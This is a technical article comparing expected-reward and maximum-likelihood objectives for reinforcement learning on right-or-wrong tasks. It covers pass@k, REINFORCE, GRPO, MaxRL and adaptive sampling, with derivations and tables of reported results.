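# Expected Reward versus Maximum Likelihood in Reinforcement Learning on Right-or-Wrong Tasks, and What Pass@k Results Show

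## Binary rewards, pass rates and the two training objectives

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the finished answer. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the right attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes, checking an answer or running a program takes few resources. It is less clear what the procedure should maximise. The usual target is the average chance of a right answer. The alternative, maximum likelihood, is to maximise the average logarithm of that chance. A perfect model would maximise both, but the two targets differ in which improvements they weight most heavily before the model reaches that point.

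*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a well-known training run of this kind. A template told the model to write out its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. For a maths problem the answer had to stand in a set format, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the reference; for a programming problem, the code had to pass a set of test cases. At each training step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its share of right answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. (The developers also rewarded correct formatting, which the theory below leaves out.)

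A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a prompt, including the reasoning. The *verifier* is the program or check that gives a finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability m(z) of the whole rollout z. Write r(z) for the verifier's reward. The *pass rate* of a prompt, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, is then

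p = Σ m(z) r(z), summed over every rollout z the model could write.

Failed rollouts have r(z) = 0, so p is the total probability of all the paths that end in a correct answer. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24. The model might compute 340 + 68 with probability 5%, compute 240 + 168 with probability 3%, or make two errors that cancel with probability 2%. If these are the only paths that end at 408, p is 10%.

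### Two objectives

The *expected-reward objective* is the pass rate averaged over prompts. Standard reinforcement learning maximises it, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the average reward equals the chance of success. The *log-likelihood objective* is the log of the pass rate, log p, averaged over prompts.

The two objectives can rank models in opposite orders. For example, model A might solve an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, while model B solves them 50% and 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 45.5% for A and 30% for B, so A is better by expected reward. The average log pass rate is −2.36 for A and −1.50 for B, so B is better by log-likelihood. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying pass rates, so one pass rate near zero greatly lowers the log-likelihood.

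The two objectives can lead to different solutions only when there is more than one prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that on a single question, maximising any increasing function of p is the same problem, and that a model flexible enough to reach p = 1 on every question maximises all such functions at once. The choice of objective matters when prompts compete for the same parameters, or when training stops before p reaches 1 everywhere, as it does in practice.

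Supervised fine-tuning also maximises a log-probability, but it is the log-probability of the exact text of a supplied worked solution. The log-likelihood objective requires only the outcome and counts every path to it. In the multiplication example, fine-tuning on the 340 + 68 solution raises the probability of the 5% path and may well lower that of the 3% path, while log p depends only on the total probability of all correct paths.

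In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) treat the reasoning as a latent variable, meaning one the data do not record, so the likelihood of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have produced it. They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by tuning a learned prefix to the prompt of Google's PaLM 2-M. Tuning on human-written solutions gave 58.6% accuracy, while their likelihood method, trained only on questions and final answers, gave 74.7%. They suspect that much of imitation training goes toward matching style, because specifying how somebody words an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument.

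The name "maximum likelihood" fits some tasks better than others. If a problem has one right final answer, log p is the log-likelihood of that answer with the reasoning summed out. If thousands of different programs would pass the tests, p is not the likelihood of any single observed answer. Davis and Recht object for this reason that the log objective is not naturally a maximum likelihood estimator unless only one response is correct. Treating the reasoning as a latent variable answers their objection for arithmetic but not for code, where the log objective has to be justified by its empirical results.

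### Why sampling gets in the way

An image classifier computes a probability for every label, so software can differentiate the logarithm of the right label's probability and adjust the parameters. A reasoning model's pass rate can't be computed directly in this way, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. DeepSeek's rollouts could run to 32,768 tokens, later to 65,536, which allows far too many possible texts to add up. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) calls direct maximisation of such a likelihood generally intractable for this reason.

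Sampling avoids the sum, but derivatives can't pass through the sampled text because text is discrete. With the same random draw, a very small change in the parameters will nearly always produce the same text and the same reward, so the reward has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Using the logarithm of the reward doesn't help either, because log 1 is 0 and log 0 is minus infinity, so the logarithm has to go outside the sum.

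What does change smoothly is the probability of each rollout, and that is enough to get the gradient of p. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

∇p = Σ r(z) ∇m(z)

∇p = Σ m(z) r(z) ∇log m(z), because ∇log m(z) = ∇m(z) / m(z)

∇p = E[ r(z) ∇log m(z) ], where E is the average over rollouts sampled from the model.

A computer can estimate the last line by sampling N rollouts, adding up the directions in parameter space that make each correct one more likely, and dividing by N. The verifier can be a black box. This method is called the "score-function estimator" because statisticians call ∇log m(z) the score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it in 1992.

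For the log objective, the chain rule gives ∇log p = ∇p / p. Each prompt's gradient has the same direction as under expected reward, but is divided by the prompt's pass rate, which is unknown and may well be estimated as zero from a small sample. Estimating this ratio is therefore a separate problem from estimating ∇p.

### Groups, baselines and advantages

In plain REINFORCE, wrong answers contribute nothing directly to the gradient estimate because their reward is 0, and the estimate is noisy. The standard fix is to subtract a number b, the *baseline*, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b times the average of ∇log m(z), which equals b Σ ∇m(z). The probabilities m(z) always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts.

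A good baseline is close to the prompt's pass rate, and the easiest way to estimate that is to sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) gives each rollout the mean reward of the others as its baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that excluding the rollout from its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. If 4 rollouts in a group of 16 are correct, then for each correct one, 3 of the other 15 succeeded, so its adjusted reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For each wrong one, 4 of the other 15 succeeded, so its adjusted reward is about 0 − 0.27 = −0.27. The update makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every adjusted reward is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step.

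A rollout's *advantage* is the number that multiplies its score in the update, here 0.8 or −0.27. The then-dominant algorithm estimated an advantage for every token. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for using one for the whole rollout, because the reward arrives only at the end and the whole text is therefore in effect a single action. It also argues that noise is a smaller problem with language models than in older uses of reinforcement learning, because a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible continuations. The experiments used rewards learned from human preferences, but the reasoning also applies to right-or-wrong marks.

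DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division changes the training objective. Davis and Recht show that the choice of advantages determines which function of the pass rate the training maximises.

### Several attempts at one prompt

Many users of these models can afford more than one try, particularly when a verifier will pick out the winner. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one prompt

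pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives the same derivation. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over its prompts, and its pass@1 is the average pass rate.

Model B overtakes model A as k grows. With ten tries, both almost certainly solve the easy prompt, but on the hard one A succeeds about 10% of the time and B about 65%. Averaged over the two prompts, pass@10 is about 55% for A and 82% for B, although A led at pass@1. Repeated sampling therefore favours the same model as the log-likelihood objective in this example. The two are linked because log p expands into a series of pass@k terms. For a real model, p is unknown, so pass@k must be estimated carefully.

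### The same question in semantic parsing

Researchers in semantic parsing argued about these objectives before language models could reason at length. A semantic parser translates a sentence into a small program. Writing the correct program for every training sentence is expensive, so the data often contain only the result that the program should produce. The program corresponds to the reasoning that language models now write before an answer.

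Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, worked with SCONE, a dataset in which a series of instructions changes a small world of objects and only the resulting states are known. They noted that the expected reward of an example equals its marginal likelihood, the probability of the right result summed over all programs. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises a sum over examples and maximum marginal likelihood a product. They then compared the two, with these accuracies (in per cent) after five instructions in SCONE's three domains:

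| Training method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-reward weights, randomised search | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood weights, randomised search | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| REINFORCE with its own sampling | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Likelihood with ordinary beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |

The top two rows differ only in how the gradient weights each program, but their results are very far apart. These models started from random parameters, so correct programs were extremely improbable and expected reward gave them almost no weight. The likelihood gradient rescales the weights of the successful programs for each example so that they always sum to 1. Guu and colleagues called marginal likelihood "a superior substitute" for the usual objective. However, the lower two rows are nearly level, and REINFORCE leads in two of the three domains. It needed random exploratory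 moves to make any progress, and Guu and colleagues acknowledge that these moves also distort its gradient towards more even weights, so the lower rows are not a clean comparison of the objectives either.

A year later Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, wrote marginal likelihood, REINFORCE and several other methods as special cases of one update rule. The rule has two adjustable parts, which set how strongly to favour each program and how to spread the penalty over its competitors. On a dataset of questions about tables, REINFORCE reached 2.4% test accuracy and marginal likelihood 31.0%. The same expected-reward objective reached 42.6% when a separate search policy, guided towards the right answer, chose the programs and the update corrected for the difference in probabilities. Much of REINFORCE's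 failure therefore came from never finding a correct program. Both groups also worried about programs that reach the right result by accident, a problem that persists in work on language models.

A modern base model starts from a much better position because plain sampling already produces correct rollouts on many training prompts. The argument over objectives still came back. Phan and colleagues observed that expected reward gives difficult questions little gradient, so a model may "give up" on them, and offered this as one argument for the logarithm. Davis and Recht found that several popular algorithms each maximise some increasing function of the pass rate, and saw no reason to prefer any of those functions to the pass rate itself.

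Tajwar and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that maximum likelihood is the principled objective for right-or-wrong tasks, and that the field uses reinforcement learning only "as a workaround to the non-differentiability". They describe expected reward as a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood. Their method, MaxRL, approximates the full log-likelihood more closely as the number of rollouts per prompt grows, and they report that it improves on existing methods across all the models and tasks they tested. If they are right, some of the limits that people have blamed on reinforcement learning come from the choice of objective.

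## Expected reward as the first term of the log-likelihood

The claim that expected reward is a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood rests on a short piece of algebra. For a prompt with any pass rate p above zero, the geometric series gives

1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + …

Integrating both sides from p to 1 gives

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ] = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

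The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which equals 1 − pass@k. So log p is minus the sum over k of these failure probabilities, each divided by k. The first term is −(1 − p), or p − 1. It differs from the pass rate p only by a constant, so an objective that keeps only this term has the same gradient as expected reward.

The same series can be written in terms of gradients. Differentiating pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k gives

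∇pass@k = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

The factor has a simple reading. One attempt decides the outcome only if the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and any of the k attempts can be the deciding one. Dividing by k and adding up over k brings back the geometric series for 1/p, so

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls this a harmonic mixture of pass@k gradients, after the harmonic series 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Expected reward follows only the k = 1 gradient. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, it keeps a share p of the likelihood gradient: 90% of it on a prompt with p = 0.9, but 1% on a prompt with p = 0.01. (The sum of pass@k / k grows without limit, because pass@k approaches 1. That is why the series for log p itself has to use failure probabilities.)

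The identity extends to graded rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) takes a reward between 0 and 1 and counts a rollout as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold. The objective is the log of that success probability, averaged over all thresholds. Its gradient is the same harmonic sum, with the expected best reward among k rollouts in place of pass@k. The paper describes expected reward as an arithmetic average over thresholds and its own objective as a geometric one.

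### Where one term is enough

The series expands the log-likelihood around p = 1 in powers of the failure rate. The first term alone approximates the log-likelihood well where the model already succeeds and poorly where it mostly fails. The table compares an easy prompt with a hard one. The *prompt weight* is the factor by which an objective scales the gradient of the prompt's pass rate.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.01 |
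|---|---|---|
| log p | −0.105 | −4.605 |
| First term only (p − 1) | −0.100 | −0.990 |
| First 16 terms | −0.105 | −3.227 |
| Prompt weight, expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt weight, first 16 terms | 1.11 | 14.9 |
| Prompt weight, log-likelihood | 1.11 | 100 |

The rows for 16 terms belong to a family of objectives between the two extremes. The *truncated objective* of order T keeps the first T terms:

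J_T = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1 to T.

Its prompt weight is 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1), which adds up to

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p.

At order T, the weight is pass@T/p. It equals 1 at T = 1, which gives expected reward, and approaches 1/p as T grows. An objective of order T therefore keeps a fraction pass@T of the likelihood gradient. The series converges slowly on hard prompts. Keeping 90% of the gradient takes 230 terms at p = 0.01 and 2,302 at p = 0.001.

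The truncated weight never exceeds T. At T = 16, a prompt with p = 0.001 gets a weight of 15.9 and one with p = 0.0001 gets 16.0, while the log-likelihood objective gives them weights of 1,000 and 10,000. The truncated objective therefore behaves like the log-likelihood on prompts with p well above 1/T, and like expected reward multiplied by T on prompts with p well below it. As p falls to zero, log p goes to minus infinity, but J_16 falls only to −3.38. Davis and Recht give the exact gap between the two functions as the sum of the missing terms, (1 − p)^k / k for every k above T.

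Even a moderate T can change which model scores higher on the truncated objective. Of the two models compared earlier, A (90% and 1%) scores higher up to T = 7, and B (50% and 10%) scores higher from T = 8 onward. In practice, the number of rollouts per prompt sets T because of how the sampling estimator works.

### How fast a single prompt improves

Suppose that one parameter θ controls one prompt, through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). This is the sigmoid function, and θ is the log-odds of success. Suppose also that the learner knows the gradient exactly and takes very small steps, so that training is a smooth flow. Time is then the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which gives

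expected reward: θ rises at rate p(1 − p), so p rises at rate p²(1 − p)²

log-likelihood: θ rises at rate 1 − p, so p rises at rate p(1 − p)².

Integrating these gives the time needed to get from a starting pass rate to 0.5:

| Starting pass rate | Expected reward | Truncated, T = 16 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 68 | 7.9 |

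When the starting success probability p₀ is low, training time grows roughly like 1/p₀ under expected reward and like log(1/p₀) under log-likelihood. Nearly all the difference arises while the success probability is still low. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 13.3 time units under expected reward and 10.2 under log-likelihood.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses these dynamics in a small problem with two prompts and two possible answers. It attributes the extra factor of p under expected reward to the learner producing its own training data, so a model that rarely succeeds rarely generates anything worth reinforcing. Supervised learning lacks this factor because the training data includes the right answer.

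The factor isn't an artefact of the sigmoid. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the gradient of any model's pass rate as

∇p = p(1 − p) (∇S − ∇F),

where ∇S is the average score of the successful rollouts and ∇F that of the failed ones. The toy model adds the assumption that the contrast ∇S − ∇F keeps a constant size. In a real network it changes during training, so the times in the table are a guide to the scaling and not a forecast.

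*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for linear models with orthonormal inputs, where training on one input doesn't affect another. The bounds depend on s, the standard deviation of an input's reward under the starting model. Learning the right answer takes time at least on the order of 1/s² with expected reward, and at most on the order of log(1/s) with cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss. When rewards are 0 or 1, s² equals p(1 − p), so for hard prompts the bounds are again on the order of 1/p and log(1/p).

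They also ran a test that removes the difficulty of finding a correct answer by luck. They took classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly, and pretrained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then trained it towards a single right label, which for some examples was not one of those several. Expected reward could not raise the reward on these examples in a reasonable time, though it did well on the rest. Cross-entropy quickly reached the maximum on both groups. The pattern held for handwritten digits, small photographs and sentence pairs. Since each example had one right label, cross-entropy here is exactly the log-likelihood objective. The test is therefore fairly direct evidence that expected reward can be slow even when sampling is not the problem.

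The starting probabilities also matter in problems with graded rewards. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner chooses among three actions and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, it first drifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

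### What a larger learning rate can repair

The two gradients of a single prompt differ only in length, so any slowness on that prompt under expected reward comes from the step size. Multiplying the learning rate by 128 would reduce the 1,013 time units to 7.9.

Raising the learning rate no longer solves the problem when prompts of different difficulty share it, because it multiplies every prompt's update by the same factor. For two prompts with separate parameters, one at p = 0.001 and one at p = 0.5, expected reward raises the hard prompt's log-odds at a rate of 0.001 and the easy prompt's at 0.25, about 250 times faster. Under log-likelihood the rates are 0.999 and 0.5, so the hard prompt's log-odds rise about twice as fast as the easy prompt's.

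Razin and colleagues make the same point about Adam, the standard optimiser, which rescales updates. Adam normalises the gradient of the whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. They tested larger learning rates on NarrativeQA, a question-answering task with graded rewards on which the starting model often failed to attempt the task. The default rate gave an average training reward of 0.101, while rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times as high gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning gave 0.537. The model was small by current standards, but the argument about batches doesn't depend on model size.

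The weight 1/p is never below 1, so at any given learning rate the log-likelihood objective takes longer steps. Zheng (2026) argues in *RL2ML* that comparing the objectives at equal learning rates therefore confounds the choice of objective with the size of the update, and that a fair comparison should hold that size fixed. In the two-prompt example, making every step the same length shrinks expected reward's disadvantage from 128-fold to less than twofold. The parameters then travel a total distance of about 12.7 under expected reward and 7.2 under log-likelihood before the hard prompt reaches 0.5.

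Training on expected reward brings the success rate on the easy prompt above 99% while the hard one is still near 0.1%, and only then improves the hard one. By that stage the raw gradient is almost a hundred times smaller than at the start, and a method that restores it to full length will also magnify any sampling noise. The learner also has to run out of easier prompts before it improves on the hard one. A large training set usually has plenty of prompts of intermediate difficulty, which may be why Adam didn't help with the hard inputs in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

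Prompts that share parameters can also interfere with each other. Schaul and colleagues gave their two prompts one shared parameter, which helps one prompt when it hurts the other. If the hard prompt is at p = 0.01 and the easy one at 0.5, training on expected reward makes the hard prompt worse, because the easy prompt's effect on the shared parameter outweighs all the updates that would help the hard one. Training then plateaus once the easy prompt is nearly solved. The plateaus mostly or entirely disappear with either separate parameters or supervised training.

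This interference can also occur with the log-likelihood objective. Its equations for the same setup imply that when two prompts have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the hard prompt lowers the pass rate on the easy one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar example for pass@k training, in which extra weight on a hard prompt lowers the average pass rate.

### What "first-order approximation" establishes

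The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is the right function to approximate, because any smooth function of p whose slope is 1 at p = 1 has the same first-order expansion there, up to a constant. Zheng defines a family of objectives with prompt weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives log-likelihood. Expected reward is also a first-order approximation to the γ = 2 objective, 1 − 1/p, which favours hard prompts even more strongly than the logarithm does, and to p²/2, whose weight is p and which favours easy prompts. The case for the logarithm has to come from an argument for likelihood itself or from experiments.

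*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* cites the success of maximum likelihood in supervised learning. One advantage it lists is that a model gets the best average cross-entropy score by giving each outcome a probability equal to how often it occurs. This matters for an ambiguous photograph that some people label a wolf and others a dog, but much less for a maths problem with one right answer, where likelihood and expected reward are both highest when the model answers correctly with probability 1. The comparison with supervised learning better supports a claim about speed, since training with cross-entropy doesn't stall on examples that the model gets badly wrong.

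Davis and Recht prefer a different comparison with supervised learning. Classifiers can use log loss or hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and with enough data the two give similar results. They write that "neither loss has magical properties" and expect the best rescaling of the pass rate to depend on the task. They allow that the choice may affect how training proceeds, which is where the difference appears in the one-prompt calculation.

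The logarithm can look odd as a measure of what somebody wants from a finished model, because it values every doubling of the pass rate equally. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2% exactly offsets another's fall from 90% to 45%. A user who gets one attempt per question would hardly accept that trade, and for such a user the average pass rate is the goal itself, not an approximation. The truncated objective is much less extreme. At T = 16, the fall lowers it by about 0.69 and the rise raises it by about 0.016.

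The case for likelihood is better understood as a claim about how to train than about what the goal of training should be. If the model can reach p = 1 on every prompt, the choice of objective affects only how quickly it gets there and which prompts improve first. If capacity, data or training time runs out sooner, the choice also affects which prompts end up with low pass rates. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) adds that if every prompt has its own independent policy, following the exact gradient never lowers any pass rate. On that account, lasting losses on some prompts can occur only if the prompts share something.

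A weight that depends only on a prompt's own pass rate does not account for this sharing. *CurveRL* (2026) points out that such weights implicitly treat prompts as independent. Both objectives have this limitation. Even 1/p reflects only how rarely the model succeeds on a prompt, not whether training on it will help or hurt performance on the others.

Even with independent prompts, the better choice depends on how long training lasts. Zheng's formula implies that, for one small step of fixed length, no reweighting raises the average pass rate more than the expected-reward gradient, which is by definition the direction of steepest ascent. The logarithm can achieve a higher average pass rate only over many steps, by raising the pass rates of hard prompts early to levels where the model improves on them faster. How much this early emphasis helps depends on the length of the run, the mix of prompts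 and the noise in the gradient, none of which appear in the series expansion. Decugis and colleagues accordingly complain that neither pass@k training nor the 1/p weight comes with an account of how much emphasis on hard prompts is enough.

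## Estimating the likelihood gradient from sampled answers

A sampling method can estimate the likelihood gradient, ∇p / p, without first estimating the pass rate. The trick is to write both parts as averages over rollouts:

∇log p = E[ r(z) ∇log m(z) ] / E[ r(z) ]

Since wrong rollouts have zero reward, this ratio is by definition an average over correct rollouts only:

∇log p = E[ ∇log m(z), given that z is correct ].

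The likelihood gradient is therefore the average score of the successful rollouts, without the pass rate as a factor. In the 17 × 24 example, three paths lead to 408, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. They make up 50%, 30% and 20% of correct rollouts, and the likelihood gradient weights their scores by these shares. The expected-reward gradient weights them by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If all three paths became ten times less likely, the expected-reward weights would shrink tenfold, but the likelihood weights would stay the same.

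### Dividing by the number of successes

Suppose we sample N rollouts for a prompt and K are correct. The score of a rollout z is ∇log m(z). REINFORCE estimates its gradient by summing the scores of the correct rollouts and dividing by N, while MaxRL divides the same sum by K, or uses zero if K = 0.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves in a few lines what the second estimate is worth on average. If K is at least 1, the correct rollouts are independent draws from the model's distribution over correct answers. Their average score then has mean ∇log p, whatever K happens to be. At least one of N rollouts succeeds with probability pass@N, and otherwise the estimate is zero, so

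E[estimate] = pass@N × ∇log p = [(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p] ∇p.

The factor in square brackets is the prompt weight of the truncated objective with T = N, so dividing by K gives an unbiased estimate of that objective's gradient. The estimate falls short of the true likelihood gradient only because of groups with no success, and the expected shortfall equals the terms of the series beyond the Nth. The bias of a ratio of two noisy quantities is usually harder to work out.

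On a prompt with p = 0.01, MaxRL's average prompt weight therefore rises with the number of rollouts, from 1 with a single rollout to 14.9 with 16, 72 with 128 and almost exactly 100 with 1,024. REINFORCE's average weight is 1 at every N, so more rollouts only make its estimate less noisy.

When at least one rollout in a group succeeds, the two estimates point in the same direction, but MaxRL's is N/K times as long. Zheng describes this with an *update scale*, the number that multiplies the average score of the correct rollouts. It is K/N for REINFORCE and 1 for MaxRL, so with one success in 16, REINFORCE's update is a sixteenth as long as MaxRL's.

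However, this gradient estimate is noisy. On a hard prompt, most groups with any correct rollouts have only one, and that rollout determines the direction of a full-sized step. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports the gradient's variance relative to its squared average length on image classification, mazes and GSM8K. For MaxRL, this ratio fell as the number of rollouts grew, in the same pattern as for GRPO and RLOO.

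### The MaxRL algorithm

As with REINFORCE, a baseline can reduce the noise. The usual proof that baselines are harmless doesn't carry over directly, because K depends on every rollout in the group. MaxRL instead subtracts the average score of all N rollouts, right and wrong. That average has mean zero, so subtracting it in every group leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A rollout's score then has the coefficient r/K − 1/N. With r̂ = K/N for the group's mean reward, this equals (r − r̂)/r̂, divided by N. The full procedure is:

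1. For each prompt in the batch, sample N rollouts from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on each answer and compute the mean reward r̂ = K/N.
3. If K = 0, skip the prompt.
4. Otherwise give each rollout the advantage (r − r̂)/r̂, which is N/K − 1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one.
5. Multiply each score by its advantage, average over the N rollouts, then average over the prompts in the batch (skipped ones count as zero) and update the model.

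Code that already computes group advantages needs a one-line change. This baseline is not guaranteed to lower the variance, but it did so consistently on GSM8K, on mazes and on a set of about 50,000 maths prompts, with 4 to 128 rollouts per prompt. It helped most when there were few rollouts.

Step 3 has a side effect. The baseline averages to zero over all groups, but the algorithm subtracts it only in groups with a success. Consider what it leaves out. A single rollout contributes E[(1 − r)S] = −∇p when it fails, because E[S] is zero and E[rS] is ∇p. The other N − 1 rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). The all-failure groups would therefore have contributed an average baseline of −(1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p, which means the remaining groups contribute +(1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p. Subtracting this from the order-N gradient removes its last term:

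[1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1)] ∇p − (1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p = [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−2)] ∇p.

The practical algorithm's gradient estimate is therefore unbiased for the objective of order N − 1. With 16 rollouts and p = 0.01, the prompt weight is 14.0, only slightly below the 14.9 for order N. With two rollouts per prompt, though, MaxRL has the same average gradient as expected reward, so any likelihood effect requires at least three.

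Keeping the baseline when K = 0 would preserve order N, but every rollout in such a group would get an advantage of −1. The update would then push the model away from the answers it had just sampled, with no correct answer to move towards. The baseline version of Zheng's sample code does this. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that skipping these groups is simpler and works better.

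### An example with eight rollouts

Take a group of N = 8. The table gives the advantages when two rollouts succeed and when one does.

| Method | Correct, K = 2 | Wrong, K = 2 | Correct, K = 1 | Wrong, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| MaxRL | 3 | −1 | 7 | −1 |

(RLOO's advantages are 8/7 of those in the first row.)

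In all three rows, a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when it is the only one than when there are two. The methods differ more clearly in the total advantage of the correct rollouts, which measures how strongly the update pushes towards correct answers overall. When K falls from 2 to 1, this total falls from 1.5 to 0.875 with only the mean subtracted, and from 3.46 to 2.65 under GRPO. It rises only under MaxRL, from 6 to 7.

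### When every rollout fails

If no rollout in the group is correct, the model learns nothing from the prompt under any of the three methods. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this "signal loss" in *Reinforce-Ada*. A group of 8 has no success 43% of the time at p = 0.1 and 92% of the time at p = 0.01. Their text gives 19% for p = 0.1, but that is the figure for a group of 16. A larger weight can't help, because the gradient estimate it multiplies is zero.

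A model that fails to solve a problem can often solve it with more attempts. Xiong and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on part of a training set. It solved 26.5% of the problems with one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

Their remedy is *adaptive sampling*, which uses more rollouts on harder prompts. If the model keeps trying a prompt until it gets one right answer, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, which is 2 when p = 0.5 and 100 when p = 0.01. The score of the correct rollout has mean ∇log p, so this procedure gives the gradient its likelihood weight of 1/p without requiring an estimate of p.

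A hard prompt needs about 1/p rollouts per success under both adaptive sampling and a fixed group size. With a fixed group size, those rollouts are spread over many groups, most of which contain no success. Adaptive sampling stops sampling easy prompts after a few rollouts and uses the rest of the budget on hard prompts in the same visit.

Xiong and colleagues built two versions. One estimates each prompt's pass rate, p, with either a small auxiliary network or a running count of past successes that gradually discounts old results. It then splits the likelihood weight into two factors of 1/√p, using one to set the relative number of rollouts and the other to scale the advantage. The running count includes a few imaginary prior results, so a prompt with no successes still has an estimate above zero and stays in training.

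The other version samples in rounds and needs no estimate in advance. It stops sampling a prompt once it has enough correct rollouts or, in the "balanced" variant, enough correct and enough wrong ones. The experiments capped sampling at 32 rollouts per prompt. The training step used only 4 of them, two right and two wrong where possible, so that updates took no more compute than with ordinary groups of 4.

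It is not entirely clear which objective this second version follows. Xiong and colleagues multiply the final gradient by 1/p̂, where p̂ is the success rate among all the rollouts collected, to restore the weight that they expect the selection of 4 to remove. But choosing equal numbers of right and wrong rollouts already supplies most of that weight. On a hard prompt, half the selected rollouts are correct, with an average score of ∇log p, so the update averages about ½∇log p before any correction. The extra factor, which their pseudocode omits, would make the prompt weight roughly 1/(2p²), which grows faster than likelihood's 1/p as p falls.

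For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 45.3% | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 46.1% | not given |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 47.3% | not given |
| Adaptive, estimated pass rates | 46.5% | 128 |
| Adaptive, balanced rounds | 47.6% | 290 |

On three other models, the balanced variant beat GRPO with 4 rollouts by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. These gains are modest given that a step took 2.8 times as long on the small model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. They also can't be attributed to any single change, because the adaptive runs differed from GRPO in having more samples, balanced groups and different weights. The training set left out every prompt on which the base model had failed all 16 attempts, which is where adaptive sampling ought to matter most.

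### Rejection sampling and expectation maximisation

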